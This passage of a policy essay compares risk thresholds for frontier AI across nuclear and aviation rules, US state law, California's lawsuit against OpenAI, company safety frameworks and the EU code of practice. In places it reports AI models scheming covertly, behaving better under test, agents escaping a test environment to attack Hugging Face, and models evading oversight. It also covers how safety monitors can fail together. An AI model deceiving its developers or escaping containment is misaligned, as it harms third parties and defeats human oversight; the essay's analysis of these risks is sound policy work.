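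The report takes its precedent from nuclear regulation, under which American reactor designers must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. That limit would be lax for some AI risks. Reactor operators must also have emergency plans to protect the public after an accident, whereas nobody has a tested plan for recovering from an irreversible loss of control over a very capable AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the board to set the AI limits, but suggests that it might choose a lower one for loss of control than for concentration of power.

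Researchers writing in 2026 are more doubtful about calculating such risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and an estimate of total risk cannot include a danger that nobody has listed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. They see more promise in graded standards like those of the car industry, where engineers assess a hazard and assign it a level that determines how rigorous the protection must be. Such a scheme needs only a rough idea of the risk, but it also needs agreed industry standards for each level, which frontier AI does not have.

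Feakins and colleagues also cite an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but developers are measuring failures in hundredths, while HSE and the FAA set limits in millionths and billionths.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

More testing closes this gap very slowly. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time someone attacks it, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it survives all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, the chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it is lower for any higher p. So after 3,000 attacks without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few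 to show that.

As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of tests, provided none fails. Supporting a limit of 1 in a million therefore takes 3 million tests without a failure. To confirm the FAA's figure this way, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, equivalent to flying 1,000 aircraft continuously for more than 340 years. A limit on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is even harder to support because each trial lasts a year. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

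Some of the targets are within reach of testing. The safeguards in the biological example had to stop all but one attempt in 1,000, and a developer can run 3,000 attacks on its own model. But the results are reliable only if the attacks are independent and resemble real ones. A developer may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of one question than from a single test. Real attackers search for a weakness and share it rather than choosing methods at random, and once a working method is online, the safeguard may fail almost every time someone uses that method. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during the test than afterwards.

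For similar reasons, HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it accepts that a thorough search may be informative if it keeps finding nothing.

Aviation engineers arrive at very low failure rates by combining tests with knowledge of the design. They can measure a failure rate of once in 32,000 hours, and two independent systems with that rate will both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so for these it also looks for a disciplined development process that catches errors in the requirements and design.

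AI developers combine safeguards in a similar way. If a model's training, a separate monitor and checks on customer accounts each miss 1 attack in 100, together they should miss only 1 in a million, provided that they fail independently. The FAA's definition of a "single failure" includes any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent. A prompt that gets past a model's training may well get past a monitor built from the same model, and under the FAA's definition those two safeguards would then count as one. A developer who wants credit for both has to explain why they would not fail together. That explanation is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

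### If the harm is extinction

Every calculation so far multiplies a probability by a number of deaths. This method fails if human extinction would be infinitely bad, as some people think. A 1 in 10 chance of infinite harm and a 1 in a billion chance both have infinite expected harm, so the calculation gives the same result for a reckless project and a careful one. Any safeguard that lowers the chance at all would also be worth any price.

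Feakins and colleagues accept that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They argue that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may decide to deploy once reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

ALARP gives an answer only if somebody has assigned the severity a finite value. The test compares a safeguard's cost with its benefit, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit. If the severity were infinite, the developer would have to keep buying safeguards for ever and could never deploy.

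It is possible to put a finite figure on the duty. About 8 billion people are alive, so a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a billion averts eight expected deaths. At £2 million each and with a factor of 10, the duty extends to spending £160 million a year. For a reduction of 1 in a million, it extends to £160 billion. These figures count only people now living, and including the generations that would never be born would make them much larger. A more immediate problem is that nobody can tell which of the two reductions a real safeguard achieves, and the required spending differs between them by a factor of 1,000.

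Feakins and colleagues have a stronger case if ALARP is understood as inspectors usually apply it. An inspector can see that a company has left out a cheap and effective precaution without having any view on the chance of extinction. That helps much more with deciding how to build a system than with deciding whether to build it. HSE acknowledges in its guidance that it could not use ALARP to reject a dangerous design if the essence of the business depended on that design, though it expects such cases to be rare. A company that exists to build the most capable AI possible might well claim to be such a case.

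Extinction fits better in the British framework's band of unacceptable risk, though the band's figures don't suit it. If the chance of extinction were 1 in a million a year, each person's risk would be exactly at the limit of "broadly acceptable", but the expected toll worldwide would be 8,000 deaths a year. HSE also wrote in 2001, however, that society finds some risks unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that would forbid too much, since almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to catastrophe.

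In practice, HSE considers a ban only when a risk is so high, and so hard to control, that it cannot find any measure it could trust to work. One of its few examples is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns from a solid into a vapour, which made workers' exposure very difficult to control. Regulations banned its manufacture and use in 1967. A regulator who applied the same test to artificial superintelligence would have to judge whether anyone had a method of control that could be trusted to work, but would not need to put a price on extinction.

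## Reasonable care in American state law

American states have mostly used an older and vaguer test than Britain's: reasonable care, which is the care a reasonably careful person would take in the same circumstances. Anyone who takes less and injures somebody as a result is negligent and must pay for the damage. A risk is unreasonable if a careful person would not have taken it, given the likelihood and severity of the harm, the burden of avoiding it, and the value of the activity.

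AI developers owe a duty of reasonable care even without a new law. In its analysis of an AI bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that people and companies in the state are generally liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. But it also reported concerns that AI would be hard to fit into existing law.

### A barge in New York harbour

The best-known version of the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand weighed the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and "the burden of adequate precautions" (B). The owner was negligent if B was less than P × L.

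Reasonable care is a less demanding standard than ALARP. The safeguard in the earlier British example averted deaths worth £1 million a year. Under Hand's formula, a company has to pay for it only if it costs less than £1 million, whereas ALARP could require the company to spend up to about £10 million. An American court can also count what the public would lose if a useful product arrived late, a loss that HSE leaves out. In the United States, the injured person normally has to prove that the company was careless, whereas the British Act puts the burden of proof on the employer.

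In negligence cases, courts judge the developer's conduct, whereas a numerical limit applies to the product itself. An aircraft design that exceeds one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours fails even if its engineers were conscientious. Under negligence law, a careful developer may owe nothing when its model causes a disaster, and a careless developer owes nothing if its model hurts nobody. Courts therefore usually apply the test after harm has occurred, by asking what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time.

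A developer sued over harm caused by an AI agent might try to avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. California barred this defence in 2025 with AB 316, which applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The victim still has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have turned this general duty into a safety law for frontier models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and costing over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and "take reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing,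 the developer would have had to assess its dangers and take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards".

The bill also barred a developer from releasing a model, or putting it to such internal use, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". This bar and the duty of care can give different results. Suppose a company has taken every precaution that a careful developer could, and its model would still give a novice real help with a nerve agent. The company has met its duty of care, but it cannot release the model. ALARP is least helpful for this kind of decision.

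A critical harm was any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

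The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not specify a number for "mass casualties", and the bill did not set a probability at which a risk became unreasonable.

The California Legislature gave courts four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive". They were the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A developer could therefore cite its rivals' practice as evidence, but matching that practice would not prove reasonable care. American courts have taken this view at least since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges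 they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

The bill would also have let courts apply the test before anyone was hurt. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, as well as a penalty for a violation that created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million.

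Supporters thought this was modest. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that reasonable care was the default standard in common law, and that nobody would have to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called basic risk assessments, with a ban on use only in extreme cases, "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

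### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. Newsom also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

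Neither of Newsom's objections was to reasonable care itself, and the law he signed a year later addressed neither. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenues above $500 million, and doesn't regulate by the setting in which a model is used. It drops the vetoed bill's general duty of care and its bar on release.

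Newsom's other remarks explain the change better. That September he had warned that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to CBS News, which also reported fierce opposition from start-ups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress. Newsom then ordered an expert report. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, and SB 53 provides both. Legislators therefore had a fairly clear indication of what kind of law Newsom would sign.

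SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Large developers must:

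- publish a framework for managing these risks, and comply with it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model
- send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

They must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about the risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

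Due care remains only in the law's findings, where the California Legislature observed that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". An operative clause does require a developer's framework to describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Each developer defines adequacy for itself, and the state can penalise it for departing from that definition but not for choosing a weak one.

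A company can face disputes even over rules it wrote itself. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (February 2026) covered an allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. A company that fears such claims can make its framework more careful or word it more loosely.

New York made the same change within a single bill. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, the bill barred the largest developers from deploying any model that posed "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An event counted as critical harm if it killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did $1 billion or more in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through a model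 that, without meaningful human intervention, committed what would be a serious crime.

Governors of New York can negotiate changes to a bill before they sign it. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that Governor Kathy Hochul might do this to bring the act closer to SB 53, which would help to address the complaint that companies faced a patchwork of state laws. Hochul did so in December 2025, the same month that a federal executive order directed government lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The amended act dropped the bar. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for insurance professionals, describes duties that closely follow California's, including much of the wording on critical safety incidents. However, New York added an office in its financial regulator with power to write rules. Only the attorney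 general can enforce the act, and IRMI notes that injured people have no right to sue under it.

So the two states moved from judging whether a model was too dangerous to deploy to judging whether the company had described its precautions honestly and followed them. This was a real loss, because California gave up the chance to take a developer to court before release on the sole ground that the remaining risk was unreasonable. But the loss was limited. SB 53 expressly leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so a careless company can still face an ordinary negligence claim. Published frameworks and incident reports also give a future plaintiff evidence of what the company knew.

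### Can the fear of a lawsuit keep a model safe?

Liability is a safeguard if the prospect of paying for harm makes a company more careful beforehand. Its advantage over most other standards is that the government need not know the right precaution. The developer knows its own system best and has a reason to look for the cheapest way to make it safer.

An open standard also covers dangers that legislators did not foresee, which a closed list, such as SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, can miss. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, and property damage was apparently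 far below $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had to report the incident under that list only if the agents' conduct met the clause on deception. A duty of care needs no such clause, because reasonable care includes preventing experiments from attacking other people's computers.

Critics usually object that nobody can tell in advance what the duty requires. Two juries could disagree about the same monitoring system, and a developer who guesses wrong finds out years later. Lawyers reply that surgeons and engineers have long worked under the same uncertainty, and that the alternative is a number that nobody can measure. This is a fair reply in medicine, where a court can hear from thousands of practitioners and consult decades of cases, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers and almost no precedents. SB 1047's four considerations would have helped developers understand what a court would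 look at, but not how much care would be enough.

Timing is a more serious weakness, because a court that rules after a catastrophe can only compensate the survivors. SB 1047 partly addressed this by allowing injunctions and penalties for imminent threats, but the attorney general would still have needed to learn of the danger and persuade a judge in time. An open-weight model could spread around the world before lawyers filed a motion.

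Damages also stop working as a deterrent once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, and after human extinction there would be no court to award them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $1 billion a year is worth buying under Hand's formula. But the company can lose only the $500 billion it has, which makes its own expected loss $500 million a year, and an owner who cared only about money would leave the safeguard out.

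The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the same carelessness causes 100 minor accidents for every $5 trillion disaster, a court could divide the $4.5 trillion that the company could never pay among those accidents, adding $45 billion to the damages for each. The company would then face the whole expected cost while it could still pay. The idea is sound in principle, but someone would have to estimate the ratio of accidents to disasters, and experts' estimates of such numbers differ by factors of 100 or more. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual injury, which would allow less than $100 million extra for a $10 million accident.

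Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for some of the risk in advance, but insurers also have finite funds and would have to price a danger with no history of claims. Liability works well for harms that are frequent enough to learn from and small enough for a company to pay for. Florida's case against OpenAI is closer to this kind of harm. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in the suit, including two for negligence and two for product liability, and the state alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to take more care to prevent a rare catastrophe, but it is a poor substitute for giving someone the power to stop a release.

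### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A public interest law nonprofit had already sued the company over the attack in September (Atkins 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The state's case matters more for the meaning of adequate safeguards, because Bonta argues that OpenAI lacked "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

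The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is fairly specific about what was missing:

- **Protections in the models.** OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases, but deliberately omitted or removed them for experiments and training.
- **Containment.** The company ran models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment".
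- **Monitoring.** In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. By its own account it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- **Compliance with its own rules.** OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

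Bonta adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

If Bonta can prove these facts, Hand's formula weighs against OpenAI. Earlier escapes would have made another one likely, and the potential loss was large because the models were skilled at hacking. The precautions also seem to have been affordable, since OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and better controls on its agents after the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's best defence may concern the models' missing protections, since testers often have to remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do. But testing a model without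 safeguards makes proper containment more important.

Bonta did not bring a negligence claim, however, and neither of his two claims depends on SB 53's reporting rules. One relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. A judge can determine whether OpenAI misled anyone by comparing its assurances with its conduct, without deciding how safe is safe enough. That makes the allegation easier to prove, but another developer could avoid a similar one by promising less about safety.

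The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. The court would have to weigh the danger of the testing against its social value, which is close to deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. California Attorney General Bonta argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any value unsafe testing has, and he rejects the idea that everyone else should "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments. OpenAI's leaders had earlier written that society should build resilience to AI much as it made cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. But resilience of this kind is a poor answer to unsafe testing by the companies themselves.

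OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

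Pusateri's point about other laboratories has some force as a complaint about fairness, but as a defence it resembles the tug owners' argument about radios. If every developer loses control of its agents, the whole industry's practice may be too dangerous. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that no developer knew how to prevent such escapes at a reasonable cost, but a court might then ask why the company ran the tests at all.

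Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. If it counted every misleading statement separately, the total could be far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

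The injunction matters more because a judge would have to set standards that California's legislators left to developers in SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force the company to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments, so the judge would have to specify how good the monitoring must be and what counts as secure. The order would bind only OpenAI, and no court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

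## Thresholds set in advance, from the Seoul commitments to the EU code

In California's case against OpenAI, a judge may have to decide after an incident how good the company's safeguards should have been. Developers can also commit themselves beforehand. Many leading AI companies have adopted this method, and the European Union has built its rules for frontier models around it. It has four steps:

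1. Name a severe harm, such as a chemical attack that kills thousands of people.
2. Identify the capability that would enable it. A model might, for example, be able to guide someone with an ordinary science degree through making a nerve agent.
3. Decide which safeguards a model with that capability must have.
4. Test each new model. If it has the capability and the safeguards are not ready, stop until they are.

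The level of ability in step 2 is a capability threshold. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards but is not necessarily unsafe. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, like the numerical limits that Koessler and colleagues considered. A company with only capability thresholds knows when to strengthen its safeguards, but not how strong they have to be.

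### The promises made at Seoul

Companies turned this method into an international commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) began with 16 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and others had joined by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining the threshold at which a severe risk became intolerable and how the company would stay below it. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

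This promise covers development as well as release, so as written it is stricter than most laws. But nobody could enforce it, and it depended on thresholds that most of the companies had not yet written. The companies agreed to define these thresholds, with help from governments and others, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Governments made a parallel promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China did not sign. As examples of dangerous abilities, the ministers said that a model might meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or that it might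 evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

Even if the ministers had agreed on thresholds for when risks are severe without safeguards, these would have established only when a company needs safeguards, not how much risk may remain once it has them. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and the summit produced no shared thresholds, so the companies were left to set their own.

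### What three companies counted as enough

Companies revise their frameworks often. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared several 2025 versions, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the EU's code of practice.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, May 2025) paired each capability threshold with a set of required protections. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards for such a model had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the company's security had to stop most attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 that month as a precaution, before it had established whether the model had crossed the threshold.

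OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) set two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before releasing a High model, the company needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of such harm. A Critical model needed safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders made the decision.

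Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) set "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Before the company could release a model that had reached one of these levels, staff had to make a safety case, and an internal governance body had to find the remaining risk acceptable.

The three companies were fairly specific about when they needed stronger safeguards and much vaguer about when the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic was the most concrete, because it described the attackers that its safeguards should withstand. OpenAI specified the size of the harm but set no limit on its likelihood, and a risk threshold needs both. The people in charge would decide what "acceptable" and "sufficiently" meant when the time came. Some companies also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a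 rival released a comparable model without them.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

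Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion, was 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying its competitors.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
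| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The area that includes deciding how much risk to accept had the lowest top score. Every company scored below 25% on defining this amount, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. At Seoul, the companies promised to stop if they could not keep risk below a threshold, but an outsider cannot check whether they have kept that promise if they never specified how much risk the threshold allows.

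Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. For loss of control, the companies tended to describe research directions instead of safeguards. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful company with a short document would score badly and a careless one could score well. The benchmark came from an earlier proposal by SaferAI researchers, so the exact percentages depend heavily on one organisation's view of what a good framework should contain. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

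The frameworks' wording is harder to excuse, because most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise.

### The EU's duties for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some of these promises legal force. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models as having systemic risk. The Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for the models behind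 AI agents.

Under Article 55 of the Act, a company that provides such a model has four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks

A company cannot avoid these duties by releasing its model under an open licence, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duties took effect in August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

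The Act does not limit how much systemic risk may remain. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet the four duties. Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald wrote the chapter. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the code as helping companies while other bodies develop technical standards.

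### How a company decides under the code

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, follows the same four steps as the companies' frameworks but adds more conditions. A signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others.

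For each of the four, the company defines **risk tiers**, which are mainly capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though a company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, so that the company plans for it before the model gets there. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next one.

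**Acceptance criteria** are the company's rules for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company must justify these rules for each risk and for all the risks together. This improves on approving risks one at a time, although the code contains no method for adding them up. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so a company can complete the whole process without stating a numerical limit.

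The company then applies its **safety margin**, which the code requires to be "appropriate" without setting a figure.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company explains its decision in a **model report** to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must say why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour themselves. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the Office believes the company is acting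 in good faith and has received an interim version. The Office therefore doesn't approve models in advance.

The code requires **external evaluation** by qualified evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if the company searched early and could not find suitable evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations.

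### A cyber-offence example

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at hacking. The figures in this example are invented because the EU code lets each company set its own.

1. The company starts with a scenario in which criminals use the model to shut down hospitals' computers.
2. It defines three tiers. A tier 1 model speeds up a skilled hacker's work, a tier 2 model can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself, and a tier 3 model can take over a hospital's network with ordinary defences. To measure tier 3, engineers build 20 imitation hospital networks. A model that takes over at least four of them has reached the tier, which none of the company's earlier models has done.
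3. Criminals may later find better ways to use the model, so the company adds a safety margin. It will require tier 3 safeguards for any model that takes over two networks.
4. Engineers switch off the new model's refusals and give it the tools a capable gang would have. It takes over three networks. This is short of tier 3 but within the margin, so the model needs tier 3 safeguards.
5. The company has already decided that these safeguards may let through no more than 1 in 100 attempts at misuse. Here too it wants a margin, so testers must show a failure rate of at most 1 in 200. They make 600 attempts and six succeed, which is 1 in 100. The release has to wait.
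6. Engineers improve the monitoring and testers make 600 new attempts. None succeeds, which by the rule of thumb for clean tests is just enough to support a limit of 1 in 200.
7. An external evaluator reaches similar results. The company finds the risk acceptable, releases the model and sends its report to the AI Office. One condition that would overturn its justification is the publication of a reliable way past the safeguards.

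If somebody posts such a method online a month later, the company must update its report and reassess the risk, and may have to restrict the model. If criminals use the model for a serious cyberattack, the company must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

The process is demanding, but its result depends on numbers the company chose. Suppose a rival follows the same steps with an identical model but places tier 3 at ten networks out of 20, with a margin that starts at six. Its model also takes over three networks, so the rival can release it without tier 3 safeguards.

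Even the stricter company has not capped the number of hospitals attacked, because that number also depends on how many criminals try to attack them, as in the earlier biological example.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework to help companies write their own. Its draft wording placed a model in the unacceptable tier for cyber offence if the model could autonomously carry out attacks of a certain sophistication. When METR (2025) updated the sample to draw on the final code, it warned that it did not believe the document would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

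### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that Meta refused, and according to GPAI Safeguards, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is still subject to the Act.

For the first year, companies had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also require a company to withdraw a model, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

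The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Office also sent guidance on how external evaluation should work, which may leave companies less free to choose an easy test. A separate set of requests dealt with copyright.

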